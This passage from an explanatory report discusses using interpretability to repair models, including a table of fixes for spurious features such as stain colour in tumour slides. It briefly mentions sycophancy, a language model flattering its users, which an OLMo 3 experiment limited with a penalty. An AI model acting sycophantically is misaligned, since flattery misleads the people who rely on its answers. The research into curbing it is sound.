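Orgad and colleagues do list some successes, and the clearest measured gain comes from robot learning. In 2025, Agia and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a model's behaviour, to find demonstrations that were harming a robot's performance. They achieved state-of-the-art results with only 33% of the original training data. Like removing misleading slides, this repairs the data using internal analysis. However, the gain was in a specialised robot system and does not show that the same method would improve a leading language model.

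The OLMo 3 experiment by Fel and colleagues comes closer to current language models. But ordinary training improved the model's scores on general benchmarks, while the penalty only limited sycophancy. The experiment is therefore evidence that internal analysis can prevent a side effect, but not that it can raise general performance.

Evidence is limited partly because most interpretability methods need a model's weights, and companies keep the weights of many leading models private. Outside researchers therefore can't test the methods on those models, and companies may have made gains that they haven't published. The public evidence supports using internal analysis to find and correct a known kind of fault. The only public evidence that it raises the general performance of leading models is a few claims that it inspired improvements.

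### Choosing a repair

When a model's accuracy has stalled, the choice of repair depends mainly on whether the spurious feature is known, whether minority examples can be obtained, and how much of the model can be retrained.

| Feature known? | Minority examples obtainable? | Retraining possible? | What to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Yes or no | Search for the feature; CFKD is an option if the model can be retrained, a good image generator exists and experts can judge the edits |
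| Yes | Yes | Whole network | Add examples, balance the groups and retrain, with group DRO if the worst group still lags |
| Yes | Yes | Last layer only | DFR on held-out, balanced examples |
| Yes | No | Whole network or later layers | RR-ClArC with few settings, or CFKD |
| Yes | No | None | Project out the concept direction |

"Obtainable" includes examples made by editing. If the spurious feature matches the label on every training example, no class contains both values of the feature, so P-ClArC and RR-ClArC can't estimate a direction from those examples. Edited pairs can supply the missing value, and CFKD creates its own pairs.

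Projection without retraining can help only if the network already uses the core feature.

Every row also requires some real minority examples for a final test. If only a handful exist, the laboratory should keep them for that test and choose a repair with few settings.

The tumour laboratory knows that the feature is stain colour, and it can recolour its slides, search its archive for more, and retrain the whole network. It should therefore start by adding minority slides and balancing the groups. If recolouring a slide still changes the diagnosis after that, penalising the colour direction is a reasonable next step, because RR-ClArC had the best result on symmetric Camelyon17.
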